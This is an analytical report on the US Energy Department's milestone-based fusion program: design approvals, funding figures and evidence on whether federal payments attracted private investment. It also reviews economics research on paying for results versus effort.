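No company had announced an approval by then. Thea announced on December 15 that it had submitted its design, according to Power Magazine's *Thea Energy Completes Fusion Power Plant Preconceptual Design*, and the department had approved it by January 13, 2026. Zap announced its approval on May 19, Xcimer in June and Commonwealth in August, so the four approvals came between one and eight months after the planned date.

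The companies may not have been that late, because the deadline applied to their reports, and the experts then needed time to read them. Thea's report was 200 pages long, and reviewers also visited its headquarters in New Jersey. Xcimer's was 724 pages long, according to World Nuclear News' *DOE approval of Xcimer fusion power plant preconceptual design* (2026). The submission dates for the other three designs are not public, so the department may have caused some of the delay.

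The approved designs are very different machines:

- **Helios (Thea).** The design emphasizes maintenance, with a stellarator that workers could take apart in sectors. Thea intends to run a large demonstration machine, Eos, by 2030 and Helios later in the 2030s. Thea Energy (2026) describes the approval as the final major milestone of the program, but it was the last one in the first phase only, as American Nuclear Society's *Thea Energy releases preconceptual plans for Helios fusion power plant* makes clear. The company had completed eight milestones before it and has disclosed few of them.
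- **Zap's plant.** Each module would supply about 50 megawatts, right at the size the department gave as an example. Zap Energy's *U.S. Department of Energy Approves Fusion Pilot Plant Preconceptual Design* (2026) lists the contents of the report, which include the liquid metal wall, the tritium fuel cycle, accident analysis and eventual decommissioning.
- **Athena (Xcimer).** A curtain of flowing molten salt would surround the fuel, absorb neutrons, make tritium and carry away heat. Because the salt flows, neutrons would not wear it out as they do solid walls.
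- **ARC (Commonwealth).** At 400 megawatts, it would supply about eight times as much electricity as one of Zap's modules. Commonwealth also published five peer-reviewed papers on its plasma physics in June 2026, with partial support from the Milestone program.

The designs show what each company thinks it can build, some of which is far beyond what anyone has done. Xcimer, for example, wants Athena to fire as often as once a second. At that rate, a 50-megawatt plant would need each shot to yield around 15 times as much energy as Livermore's April 2025 shot, plus enough to run the laser.

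In June 2026 Xcimer began operating Phoenix, a prototype laser that uses krypton fluoride gas instead of the glass used in most fusion lasers. The laser produces a pulse lasting about a millionth of a second, which is far too long to compress a fuel pellet, so a second stage shortens it to billionths of a second. Phoenix is meant to show that the two stages work together. Xcimer has not said whether Phoenix counts as a milestone.

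Commonwealth Fusion Systems' roadmap has the advantage that its SPARC machine is already under construction. The company reported in August 2026 that SPARC was almost 80 percent complete. SPARC will not breed its own tritium, so the company has arranged to test tritium breeding for ARC at a new UK Atomic Energy Authority facility.

Realta's approval is less certain. Distill Intelligence's *Realta Fusion received DOE approval for Hammir-DT design* reports that the department has approved the company's design for a tandem mirror plant, but Distill Intelligence compiles company news automatically. The evidence for the other four companies is stronger because it includes a statement from each company and, in most cases, a quotation from an official. The report about Realta is plausible, since the company had met an early milestone and was still describing a pilot plant for the mid-2030s.

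The other three companies have announced no approval. Tokamak Energy showed its design to physicists at a conference in October 2024. The company says the plant would produce 800 megawatts of fusion power and 85 megawatts of net electricity (Tokamak Energy, 2024). At 40 percent efficiency, 800 megawatts of heat would make about 320 megawatts of electricity, and the plant would use roughly 235 of those to run itself, leaving a thin margin.

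Type One held a formal review of its Infinity Two plant in May 2025. The board included outside experts, but Type One's own chief technology officer chaired it (Type One Energy, 2025), so the review differed from one by a panel that the department chose.

Type One has made progress with a regulator and a utility, though its federal milestones have not been in the news. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Tennessee had issued the company a license for its site at a retired coal plant, where it wants to start a prototype in 2029 and a 400-megawatt plant in 2034. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, owns the site.

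Focused Energy's last known milestones are the two from 2024. The American Nuclear Society's *University of Rochester and Focused Energy establish $6.9 million partnership* mentioned only those two in its 2026 summary of the company's record.

### Who has moved to the second phase

Xcimer's agreement of October 2026 is worth up to $30.5 million, more than three times its first award. The work includes testing full-scale subsystems, validating the engineering and preparing to demonstrate an integrated plant, according to World Nuclear News. Neither the company nor the department has published the individual milestones, the payment for each or the private share of the cost, though Galloway said most of the investment would remain private.

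Thea, Zap and Commonwealth became eligible to negotiate a second agreement when the department approved their designs, but none has announced one. In August 2026, Commonwealth was still describing its approved milestones as part of the current, first phase. The companies could still be negotiating. The first round of talks took a year, and Xcimer's agreement came about four months after its design approval.

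No company has publicly reported missing a milestone, and none appears to have left the program. This is weak evidence that no company has missed one, because the department and the companies announce successes while the terms of the agreements are confidential. Three companies had no announced design approval a year after the planned date. Each may be late, under review, in dispute with the department, or already approved but not saying so publicly.

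Zap is the clearest case of a company that has changed course. When the department selected it in 2023, it spoke only of a fusion pilot plant (Zap Energy, 2023). By May 2026 it had a new chief executive, Zabrina Johal, and said it was building an "integrated nuclear energy platform" that combines fission, fusion and hybrids of the two. Its fusion design still passed review. But Zap can now put its staff and its investors' money into fission instead, and a milestone agreement gives the department little say over that beyond withholding payment for fusion work Zap doesn't do.

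### From $415 million authorized to $9.7 million on record

After Congress appropriates money for the program, the department obligates it, meaning it commits the money in a signed agreement. The department then holds the money until the company earns it. Headlines about the program often use figures from different stages of this process.

| Amount | Stage |
|---|---|
| $415 million | Authorized by Congress through fiscal year 2027 |
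| $90 million | Appropriated by June 2024 |
| $46 million | Obligated for the first 18 months of all eight companies |
| $25 million | Offered in June 2025 for new companies and added capabilities |
| $30.5 million | Ceiling of Xcimer's second-phase agreement |
| $9.7 million | Reported as earned, all by Commonwealth |

The total paid is not public, but it is surely more than $9.7 million. Commonwealth had up to $5.3 million left to earn in the first phase when the department approved its plant design and roadmap. If Commonwealth, Xcimer and Zap have completed every first-phase milestone, they have earned $29 million between them. Thea has also earned some or all of its award. A total between $29 million and $46 million therefore seems likely, but it depends on that assumption, and no published account confirms it.

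The second phase could cost far more than the money left for it. Of the $90 million that Congress had appropriated by mid-2024, $44 million remained after the first-phase commitments, and Xcimer's agreement alone would use more than two-thirds of that. If all eight companies received as much as Xcimer, the second phase would cost $244 million. If only the four companies with well-documented approvals did, it would cost $122 million. The $415 million ceiling could cover either sum, but only if Congress appropriated much more of it.

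DOE's budget for public-private fusion partnerships grew for a time. Its *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2026 Congressional Justification* lists $45 million for fiscal 2024, $71.2 million for fiscal 2025, and a request for $130 million for fiscal 2026. The Milestone program gets only part of this money, which also pays for vouchers that let startups use national laboratories, research by outside scientists on private machines, and new shared test stands.

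The request would have raised spending on partnerships while cutting the total fusion budget by $45 million. Most of the savings would have come from ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, whose US contribution would have fallen from $200 million to $77.5 million. For the Milestone program, the department proposed to fund later phases only for teams that "successfully met their initial milestones". Congress can appropriate a different amount from the one requested.

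Even the increased amounts are small compared with the department's other spending. In January 2025, on the day it confirmed the first five milestones, the department also announced $107 million for six teams of laboratories and universities working on materials, fuel and simulation, more than twice the first-phase commitment to all eight companies. Those teams do work that the companies need but no single company would pay for, such as testing blankets for making tritium.

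### The 2025 reopening

In June 2025 the department looked for more companies to fund. It had $10 million for new companies and $15 million for "capability enhancements", work in areas such as materials, simulation or the fuel cycle that a team would add to a Milestone award. Colleen Nehl, who manages the department's public-private partnerships in fusion, said in a webinar that new firms had entered the field since 2023, and that the original eight no longer represented it as well as they had. She also argued that more milestone money could offer taxpayers a good return.

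The timetable was short. The webinar was on June 4, two-page outlines were due on June 12, and full applications were due on June 27. The department wanted to make the awards by September 30, the end of the fiscal year. In the first round, almost 21 months passed between the call for applications and the last signed agreement.

To save time, the department stopped negotiating legal terms, which had taken longest. *Additional Topics in Fusion Energy Sciences* (Nehl, King and colleagues) offered applicants the legal terms the first eight companies had negotiated, with no changes. Everyone would be on fixed payments and would cover at least half the cost, so reimbursement was no longer an option. Milestones were still negotiable. If the legal terms were good enough for later entrants, the year of talks in 2023 and 2024 was partly a one-time step in setting up the program.

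When asked whether there was enough time to make awards that year, Nehl and her colleagues answered, "We hope so". They said a repeat of the call in fiscal 2026 would depend on appropriations. The outcome is unclear, but the department does not appear to have announced any new Milestone companies, and in 2026 Commonwealth and others still referred to the eight chosen in 2023 when describing the program.

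### A roadmap without a budget

On June 9, 2026, the department published its final fusion roadmap, drawn up with more than 800 scientists and engineers. DOE's *Energy Department Releases Finalized Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* sets a goal of commercial fusion power in the mid-2030s and makes a new Office of Fusion responsible for carrying out the roadmap. Public-private partnerships are one of the roadmap's main elements. The department said that the roadmap does not commit it to any level of funding and that the timelines depend on Congress.

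The administration's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut total fusion funding by roughly $40 million (Marshall, 2026, *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity*). The cut could spare the Milestone program, as the fiscal 2026 request did when it cut ITER and raised spending on partnerships, or it could reduce funding for the program's second phase just as companies become eligible for it.

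Timing adds to the difficulty, because the Milestone program's authorization ends on September 30, 2027. Under the original schedule, the third phase would have started in mid-2027 and lasted two years, so nearly all of it would have come after that date. Xcimer signed for its second phase only in October 2026. If that phase takes the planned 18 months, it will run until about April 2028. Congress can appropriate money after an authorization lapses, and it often does. But a company deciding whether to spend its investors' cash on a milestone due in 2028 has to consider the chance that there will be no federal money to pay for it.

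## Did the public payments bring in the private money?

The Energy Department's main argument for a larger Milestone program is that a little federal money brings in a lot of private money. In January 2025 it announced that the eight companies had together raised over $350 million from investors since being selected, compared with the $46 million the department had committed, and wrote that the program "acts as a catalyst". That June, according to the American Nuclear Society, Colleen Nehl used the same figures to explain why the department wanted to fund more companies.

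The argument holds only if investors would otherwise have kept at least part of the $350 million out of fusion. Economists use the term "additionality" for private spending or progress that would not have happened without public money. It is hard to measure here because investors were already putting billions into fusion, most of it into companies outside the program.

### From $1.9 billion to $14.2 billion

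The Fusion Industry Association, a trade group, has surveyed private fusion companies every year since 2021. Its first survey found that they had received over $1.8 billion from investors since the 1990s, according to Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026). They have since raised more than twice that in a single year. The figures below for years up to 2025 come from the association's *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025), and those for 2026 come from SolarQuarter's *Private Fusion Industry Reaches $14.24 Billion Investment Milestone* (2026).

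| Survey (middle of the year) | Total raised to date | Private money added | Public money added | Largest rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1.9 billion | – | – | – |
| 2022 | $4.8 billion | $2.9 billion | $32 million | Commonwealth $1.8 billion |
| 2023 | $6.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $155 million | TAE $250 million, ENN $200 million |
| 2024 | $7.1 billion | $0.8 billion | $154 million | Xcimer $100 million, SHINE $90 million |
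| 2025 | $9.8 billion | $2.2 billion | $369 million | Pacific Fusion $900 million, Helion $425 million |
| 2026 | $14.2 billion | $4.3 billion | $186 million | Commonwealth $863 million, Proxima $518 million, Helion $465 million |

The table leaves out Commonwealth's latest round because the company announced it on July 30, 2026, after the survey. The $1 billion round brought the company's total to $4 billion, according to Climate Solutions News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1bn for Commercial Fusion* (2026).

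These figures are approximate because companies answer the survey voluntarily, and the Fusion Industry Association (2023) describes the data as "entirely self-reported". Fusion for Energy, the European Union agency that supplies Europe's share of ITER, keeps a separate count. By June 2025 it had recorded about $11.6 billion in funding, compared with the trade group's $9.8 billion, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Funding growth for private fusion companies* (2025). The agency found 77 companies, while 53 answered the survey.

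Four companies received most of the money. By mid-2025 Commonwealth, TAE, Helion and Pacific Fusion had raised $5.3 billion of the $9.8 billion. Five companies, all American, have now each raised more than $1 billion: those four and SHINE, which also sells medical isotopes. Commonwealth is the only one of the five in the Milestone program.

The slowest year in the table began just after the department named its eight winners in May 2023. Investors were avoiding most young technology companies at the time. World Nuclear News' *Fusion funding and jobs growing fast, says key industry report* (2024) quotes Andrew Holland of the Fusion Industry Association on "continued challenges in raising capital" for such ventures. The slow year therefore doesn't count against the program, but any effect the awards had on investors was too small to stand out against the general decline.

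### Why investors came

Commonwealth raised its $1.8 billion round in December 2021, three months after it and MIT ran a large magnet at a field of 20 tesla. The magnet was wound from a new kind of tape containing a "high-temperature" superconductor, which can carry current without resistance in much stronger magnetic fields than most superconductors can.

Stronger magnets matter so much because the plasma's pressure in a tokamak can reach only some fraction of the magnetic field's pressure, which rises with the square of the field. The fusion power from each cubic meter rises roughly with the square of the plasma's pressure. Doubling the field can therefore produce as much as sixteen times the fusion power from the same volume, or the same power from a much smaller machine, which a private company might be able to afford.

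The investment firm General Catalyst traces its interest in fusion to the ignition result at Livermore in December 2022. The firm was studying energy investments in early 2023, and the result prompted "intrigue and enthusiasm across our entire firm", according to General Catalyst's *Our Investment in Pacific Fusion* (2024). It went on to lead the $900 million round for Pacific Fusion, which compresses its fuel with pulses of electric current. General Catalyst also cites record results from Sandia National Laboratories and the founders' experience in government research programs. In this case, public money spent on laboratories and staff years earlier helped bring in private money.

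Fusion companies then began to sign customers. Microsoft agreed in 2023 to buy electricity from Helion's first plant, and Google agreed in June 2025 to take 200 megawatts from Commonwealth's ARC plant while also investing in the company. Five companies now have a power purchase agreement or a similar deal. AI's energy demands are speeding up these deals, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (2026). A signed buyer removes one reason for an investor to refuse, though it doesn't make the physics any easier.

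The mix of investors has changed too. Venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies and expect most of them to fail, supplied much of the early money. Oil companies, a steelmaker and government-backed funds have since joined them. Commonwealth says that sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and infrastructure investors, which it did not name, anchored its latest round. It attributes their investment to progress on SPARC, according to Fusion Energy Base's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises $1 billion*.

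Even so, companies told the 2026 survey that they still needed an average of $2.7 billion each to build a commercial plant.

### Where the $350 million came from

The department has not published a breakdown of its figure, but three financing rounds in 2024 would account for it. Xcimer raised $100 million in June, Zap $130 million in October and Tokamak Energy $125 million in November, for a total of $355 million. More than a third of that went to Tokamak Energy, which also sells magnets.

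The department had paid out very little when those rounds closed. It finished negotiating the agreements only in June 2024, and no company announced a completed milestone before November 2024. Investors could have reacted to the department's choice of companies or the prospect of payments, but hardly to the payments themselves.

The table below shows how much the eight companies had raised by mid-2025 and how much of that they had raised since selection. The totals come from the Fusion Industry Association's 2025 survey. The middle column adds up the large rounds reported in the association's 2024 and 2025 surveys, except for Thea, where it is the increase from the $23 million listed in Holland (2023). The last column is the difference between the other two.

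| Company | Total declared by mid-2025 | Raised since selection | Raised before selection (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth | $2,060 million | No large round | $2,060 million |
| Zap | $338 million | $130 million | $208 million |
| Tokamak Energy | $335 million | $125 million | $210 million |
| Focused Energy | $200 million | $110 million | $90 million |
| Xcimer | $120 million | $100 million | $20 million |
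| Type One | $84 million | $64 million | $20 million |
| Realta | $50 million | $36 million | $14 million |
| Thea | $30 million | $7 million | $23 million |
| All eight | $3,217 million | $572 million | $2,645 million |

The split is rough, because the totals may include public grants and the surveys may leave out small rounds. It still shows that the eight companies had raised more than four-fifths of their money before the department chose them.

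Two companies without awards, Pacific Fusion and Helion, together raised $1.39 billion between mid-2023 and mid-2025, more than twice as much as all eight awardees combined over the same period. Neither is a perfect comparison. Pacific Fusion was founded in 2023, after the department's deadline, so it could not have applied in the first round. Helion could have, but the department keeps the names of unsuccessful applicants private, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

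Another test is whether the awardees' share of all fusion investment rose after selection. Commonwealth has to be left out because its 2021 round would dominate the totals. The other seven awardees' share of the remaining investment rose from about 14 percent before selection to about 16 percent in the next two survey years. But Pacific Fusion's $900 million makes up a quarter of the money raised in those two years, and without it the awardees' share would be 22 percent. Because one round changes the result this much, the comparison can't show whether the awards had a modest effect or none.

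A larger increase would not have proved much either, because the department chose companies partly for their ability to raise money. Business and financial viability counted for 30 percent of the score, applicants described their fundraising plans, and the official making the final choice could consider how much private money would accompany each federal dollar. A company that scored well on these points would probably have raised more than its rivals even without an award. Companies with fixed-sum agreements also had to cover more than half of their project costs, so some of the private money was a condition of taking part.

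Commonwealth has raised $1.86 billion since the department made its claim. With the $350 million, that makes $2.2 billion, or about $48 of private money for each federal dollar committed, up from less than $8. The timing suggests the program caused little of the increase. Commonwealth announced its $863 million round in August 2025, more than a month before it reported that the department's experts had approved its magnet test. It announced the $1 billion round in July 2026 and the approval of its plant design in August. Investors may have heard about the reviews privately, but they could also see a nearly finished machine, which Commonwealth had been paying for mainly with money raised in 2021.

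The payments may also have added little to technical progress. Commonwealth would very likely have tested SPARC's magnets before installing them even without the payment, so the department's $8 million bought independent confirmation of the result and saved the company's shareholders a little money.

### When investors pay by milestone themselves

Pacific Fusion's investors used a version of the same method without government involvement. They committed all $900 million in 2024 but release it only as the company reaches milestones agreed in advance.

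Ordinary venture funding already works in stages. A company raises enough for a year or two, shows results and goes back to investors for more. Simon Woodruff, an adviser to the industry, said in Fusion Energy Insights' *Pacific Fusion comes out of stealth mode with $900m funding announcement* that "there always was milestone-based funding", but that Pacific Fusion's differs because its milestones go all the way to a Q above 1.

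Under the usual system, a company can meet its technical goal during a downturn and still run out of money because investors are scarce. General Catalyst had watched companies fail this way. Managers also spend months raising money. If investors commit the money at the start but release it only as the company meets milestones, the company is protected from the market and investors avoid paying for later stages if the early work fails.

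In June 2026 Pacific Fusion earned another release of money from its investors by testing a prototype of the module that will supply its current pulses. Choo reports in *Pacific Fusion achieves 440 gigawatts in 80 nanoseconds* that the prototype, about a third of a full module, reached a peak output of 440 gigawatts for 80 billionths of a second. Because the pulse was so short, it delivered only about as much energy as a 10-watt bulb uses in an hour. The result let the company plan to break ground on its demonstration plant that summer. The investors did not disclose how much they released.

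The private arrangement differs from the department's in three ways that matter for the company:

| | Pacific Fusion's investors | Milestone program |
|---|---|---|
| What the money pays for | The next stage of work | The stage just completed |
| What the company gives up | Shares | No shares, but it must cover more than half the cost under a fixed-sum agreement |
| Who decides whether it met the milestone | Its own investors | Experts chosen by the department |

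Pacific Fusion therefore has cash for the next stage as soon as it finishes the last one. Its investors also have better information than an outside panel, because General Catalyst's chief executive and two other backers joined the board, according to Nuclear Engineering International. But shareholders have reasons to be lenient, since refusing to release money could destroy the value of their shares. They also have no reason to tell anyone else what they learned, whereas the department at least announces which milestones a company has met.

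Few companies can get such terms. Pacific Fusion's chief executive, Eric Lander, had led a large part of the Human Genome Project, and his colleagues included senior people from Livermore. An unknown founder with a promising device might gain much more from official approval than Pacific Fusion would.

### What happened when the department gave small grants

The strongest evidence on whether Energy Department money attracts private investors comes from a much older program, Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), in which federal agencies reserve part of their research budgets for small companies. Firms first compete for a Phase 1 grant, which was worth up to $150,000 in 2013 and pays for about nine months of early testing. Phase 1 winners can apply for a Phase 2 grant of up to $1 million. The companies do not have to match the money, and the government takes no shares in them.

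The $350 million is hard to interpret because winners are usually better companies to begin with. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), the economist Sabrina Howell solved this problem by comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff for a grant. Department officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would receive money, which a separate office decided. If that office funded two companies, the second and third on the list were probably much alike, but only the second got a grant. Comparing such pairs across hundreds of competitions comes close to a randomized experiment.

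A Phase 1 grant raised the chance that a company would later receive venture capital from 10 to 19 percent. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), the earlier version of the paper, found that more than two-thirds of the effect appeared within two years. Winners were also more likely to earn revenue and produced more patents. The effect was largest for the youngest companies, for newer technologies such as solar and wind, and at times when venture capital was scarce.

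Phase 2 grants were several times larger than Phase 1 grants but had little or no effect on venture funding. Howell wrote in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that nearly 40 percent of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2, and that these were disproportionately companies that had already attracted investors. The companies that did apply therefore tended to be those without investors. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, found no significant effect of Phase 2 on employment, payroll or revenue either. She had to use a simpler comparison for Phase 2 that would tend to exaggerate the benefits, which makes the lack of an effect more convincing.

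Later research on the Air Force's small-business grants compared two kinds of competition. In conventional competitions, the Air Force specified what it wanted, such as a replacement for the silver paint on aircraft. In open ones, companies proposed whatever they thought it would need. Winning an open competition increased a company's chance of receiving venture capital, while winning a conventional one had no measurable effect. The Milestone program is more like the open kind because each company proposes its own machine and milestones. But Howell also found signs that grants displaced private money at larger companies that won many awards, in both the Air Force and Energy Department programs.

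The Phase 1 grants Howell studied went mostly to companies with no venture funding, so the findings suggest looking for an effect among the smallest fusion companies. Commonwealth's maximum first-phase award was less than 1 percent of what it had already raised, while Xcimer's was about 45 percent. Xcimer, Type One, Realta and Thea had raised about $77 million between them before selection, and they raised another $207 million by mid-2025. This is the best evidence that the program brought in private money, but it is not strong, because Proxima Fusion, a German company founded in 2023, raised $200 million by mid-2025 without an award.

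### Is it the cash or the approval?

The department says that both its cash and its verification of milestones help companies raise private money. Verification would cost a government much less than cash, so it matters which one investors respond to.

Howell tested three explanations for the Phase 1 result:

- **Certification.** Winning tells investors that experts think well of the company. If the experts could pick good companies, the ones they ranked higher should have done better later. The rankings turned out to predict nothing about later success, so investors had no reason to treat an award as a sign of quality.
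- **Cash in the bank.** Any extra money makes a company easier to finance, however it spends it. In that case $1 million should have helped more than $150,000, but Phase 2 did little.
- **Prototyping.** The company uses the grant to build and test something that investors can judge for themselves. Howell concluded that this was the most likely explanation, though she could not rule out some effect of certification.

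Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that generates electricity from ocean waves, won a Phase 1 grant in May 2011 and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Its chief executive told Howell that the testing had helped but that the award had no value as a mark of quality. Nearly all of the thirty venture capitalists she interviewed agreed.

Milestone payments are least able to help with prototyping, which an SBIR grant funds directly. A milestone payment arrives after the test, so it can help only with the next one. A funder that wants to help companies with no investors yet would do better to give them small grants first.

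Howell's evidence against certification applies more to the department's selection of companies than to its approval of milestones. SBIR officials judged proposals, so they were predicting which companies would succeed, as the department was when it selected its eight companies in 2023. Commonwealth Fusion Systems says its selection "sent a signal to investors", but the small-grant results are a reason to doubt that such signals are worth much. A panel that approves a magnet test is checking something that has already happened. Investors could reasonably trust its judgment more, particularly if they lack their own plasma physicists.

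The companies say that approval matters. Zap's chief executive, for example, said he valued membership more than the money. But the companies also have an interest in saying so, since they want a larger program. A company that joined the program for $0 would help separate the effect of approval from the effect of the money, but none is publicly known to have done so.

### What data would settle the question

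The department has the 2022 applications from the companies it turned down, and its reviewers' scores show which of them came close to winning. Comparing the later fundraising of those companies with that of the narrow winners would remove much of the selection bias. Howell got access to confidential rankings for her study by working for the department without pay. But she had data on thousands of companies, while the fusion program has only eight winners. No statistical method can produce a reliable average from eight companies when one has raised more than all the others combined.

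Detailed histories of individual companies would therefore be more useful. Researchers could ask investors when they committed their money, what they knew about the department's review then, and whether any of their contracts required federal approval before funds were released. Share prices would also help. If a company's share price rose just after a panel approved its work, and investors had already seen the test results, the increase would be an estimate of the approval's value. Companies' budgets from before selection would show which milestones they had already planned and whether the payments made them happen sooner.

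The National Academy of Sciences could collect this evidence for the review it must carry out, probably by 2028. A future round could produce better evidence if the department had more good applicants than money. It could then choose by lottery among those its reviewers scored about equally, and offer verification without payment to some of those not chosen.

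## When does paying for results work better than paying for effort?

The fusion program is too small to show whether milestones work better than grants, but economists have studied the same choice in other settings, from teachers' pay to vaccines. The basic argument for paying for results is that a funder can rarely see how well a recipient is working, and a payment that depends on the outcome gives the recipient a reason to work well anyway. The basic argument against it is that a good project can fail through bad luck, and a recipient who cannot absorb the loss will want more money for taking the risk.

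When a funder chooses between paying by result and giving a grant, a company's wealth often matters less than how much of its work the funder can measure. A funder that considered only wealth would pay rich companies by result and give poor ones grants.

### The parts of a job that nobody measures

Most jobs have several parts, some much easier to measure than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how a bonus for one part affects the rest. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but largely miss curiosity and creative thinking. A bonus for scores makes teachers work harder on basic skills, partly by spending less time on everything else. It can also tempt them to cheat. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave students the answers to a state test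 to improve her rating.

If the school cannot measure the other task at all, the best bonus for the measured one is

bonus = (value of measured task − value of unmeasured task × displacement) ÷ (1 + risk term)

Displacement is how much time the teacher takes from the unmeasured task for each extra hour on the measured one. The risk term grows with noise in the measurement and with the teacher's dislike of uncertain pay. Suppose a test measures basic skills but not creative thinking, and an extra hour is worth $10 to the school if spent on basic skills and $15 if spent on creative thinking. If each extra hour on basic skills displaces 36 minutes of creative thinking, the school loses $9 for every $10 it gains, so the bonus should be at most $1 an hour. If it displaces a full hour, the school should pay no bonus, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

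Paying for one task can also increase effort on others, because some tasks make others easier. For example, a company that builds a fusion magnet on a production line also learns how to run the line. In such cases the bonus should be larger than the measured task alone would justify.

Holmstrom and Milgrom used the same reasoning to explain why contracts for remodeling a house rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. The owner also wants care, courtesy and good advice, which a contract can't easily specify. In their model, a contractor on a flat fee will do a certain amount of work and divide it as the owner asks. If the owner offers a bonus for speed, the contractor puts all the effort into speed and none into the careful work that makes the job worth doing. The best bonus is therefore zero, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. Buyers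 of commercial buildings do use deadline clauses, because the work is more standardized and they can check its quality.

The model's prediction is too extreme, since real contractors have reputations to protect and would not drop all careful work for a small bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a simpler explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design and each change would void the deadline. Research plans change for similar reasons, so fixed milestones have the same problem.

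One way to keep strong incentives without losing the unmeasured work is to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, and to pay only those doing the measurable tasks by result. The Energy Department does something like this when it pays companies for hardware milestones and gives laboratories and universities grants for research on materials and fuel.

Paying for results can also work when the recipient owns whatever nobody can measure. Fast-food chains franchise most of their stores and run the rest themselves. In the cases Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, the franchisees kept at least 90 percent of sales, while managers of company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive pay. A manager with a large sales bonus might let the store run down, but a franchisee who did that would lose part of their own investment. A fusion company is in a similar position to the franchisee,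 because if it passes a magnet test with a design that is too expensive to manufacture, the milestone payment will not make up for the power plants it cannot sell.

### Why early failure has to be affordable

Milestone payments also require both sides to describe the right result before the work starts, which is harder when the purpose is to discover something. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) studied a worker who can either repeat a familiar method or try a new one that will probably do worse at first but might turn out much better.

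An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose the familiar method succeeds 60 percent of the time. The new one has a 45 percent chance of always working and a 55 percent chance of never working, and one attempt reveals which. Over two attempts, the familiar method produces 1.2 successes on average. A worker who tries the new method first, and switches back if it fails, averages 1.23. Over ten attempts the difference is much larger, about 7.5 successes against 6.

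Now suppose the funder ends the project if the first attempt fails. The new method then averages 0.90 successes over up to two attempts, and the familiar one averages 0.96. A worker paid for each success will choose the familiar method, although the new one would have been better for everyone if the funder had allowed a second attempt after a failure.

Manso concluded that the best contract for exploration tolerates early failure, sometimes even rewards it, and pays well for later success. Someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. The funder has to commit to this in advance, because it will be tempted to stop paying after a failure. The funder should also give prompt feedback so that the worker doesn't waste time on an approach that has already failed. The threat of termination discourages people from trying new methods, but it also discourages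 them from doing nothing. Either effect can be larger, so Manso did not find that the threat is always harmful.

Milestone payments are nearly the opposite of this contract, because a company earns nothing for a failed test and the later phases of the fusion program have no guaranteed funding. The Energy Department's flexibility about missed milestones looks like a strength by Manso's reasoning. Patient investors in the companies can also tolerate failure in the department's place.

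### Two ways of funding biologists

In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised dropping the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all the money into the third project anyway. When the grant came up for renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Capecchi shared the 2007 Nobel Prize for the work.

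This story comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), which tested whether funding rules affect how often scientists take such risks. The paper compared NIH grants with the investigator program of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit. A typical NIH grant pays for a defined project for three to five years, and renewal depends heavily on what the project has produced. The Hughes institute chooses people instead of projects and supports them for about five years at a time. It expects to renew them at least once, and it gives anyone it drops two more years of funding to find other support.

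The institute's reviewers are also more lenient at the first review. They ended 15.5 percent of appointments then and 28 percent of the remainder at the second review. Publishing important papers clearly improved a scientist's chances of renewal only at the second review, so the program fits Manso's description of tolerating early failure and rewarding later success.

The study followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and were then funded mainly by the NIH. The researchers dropped people with no good match in the other group, which left 69 Hughes scientists and 348 in the comparison group. They then weighted the comparison group to resemble the Hughes scientists in earlier papers, funding, field and age, and compared how much each group's output changed.

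The study's preferred estimate is that a Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent and nearly doubled the number that ranked among the most cited 1 percent. Hughes scientists also moved to new topics more often and published 35 percent more papers that did worse than any of their earlier work. When they applied for NIH grants, reviewers scored their proposals worse than the comparison group's proposals.

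The most useful finding is that the Hughes scientists had more failures as well as more successes. If the institute had simply picked better scientists, they should have had fewer failures. Azoulay and colleagues still could not rule out that the institute's judges were good at spotting people who were about to do something bold. They had no information on the runners-up, so they couldn't compare narrow winners with narrow losers, as Howell did for the Energy Department's small grants. Hughes scientists also had much more money, and they did not publish more papers per dollar.

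The two groups published at about the same rate for three years after appointment, and the Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder that checked at 18 months, the length of the fusion program's first phase, would have seen no benefit.

Neither of these funders withholds money until the work is done, so the study doesn't test milestone payments directly. The Hughes institute also pays for results in a sense, since it renews people based on their five best papers, but it doesn't decide in advance what the results should be.

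### A vaccine that donors could describe exactly

Pneumococcal vaccines involved almost none of this uncertainty. Pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, was killing more than 700,000 children under five each year in developing countries. A vaccine already existed for the strains common in rich countries, and vaccines covering the strains in poor countries had reached late-stage trials. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design its terms, describe them in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020).

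The donors expected poor countries to need 200 million doses a year. A company that promised to supply 15 percent of that, or 30 million doses a year, would receive 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million, as an extra payment on its first doses. In return, the company had to sell to 73 poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, and both promised more later.

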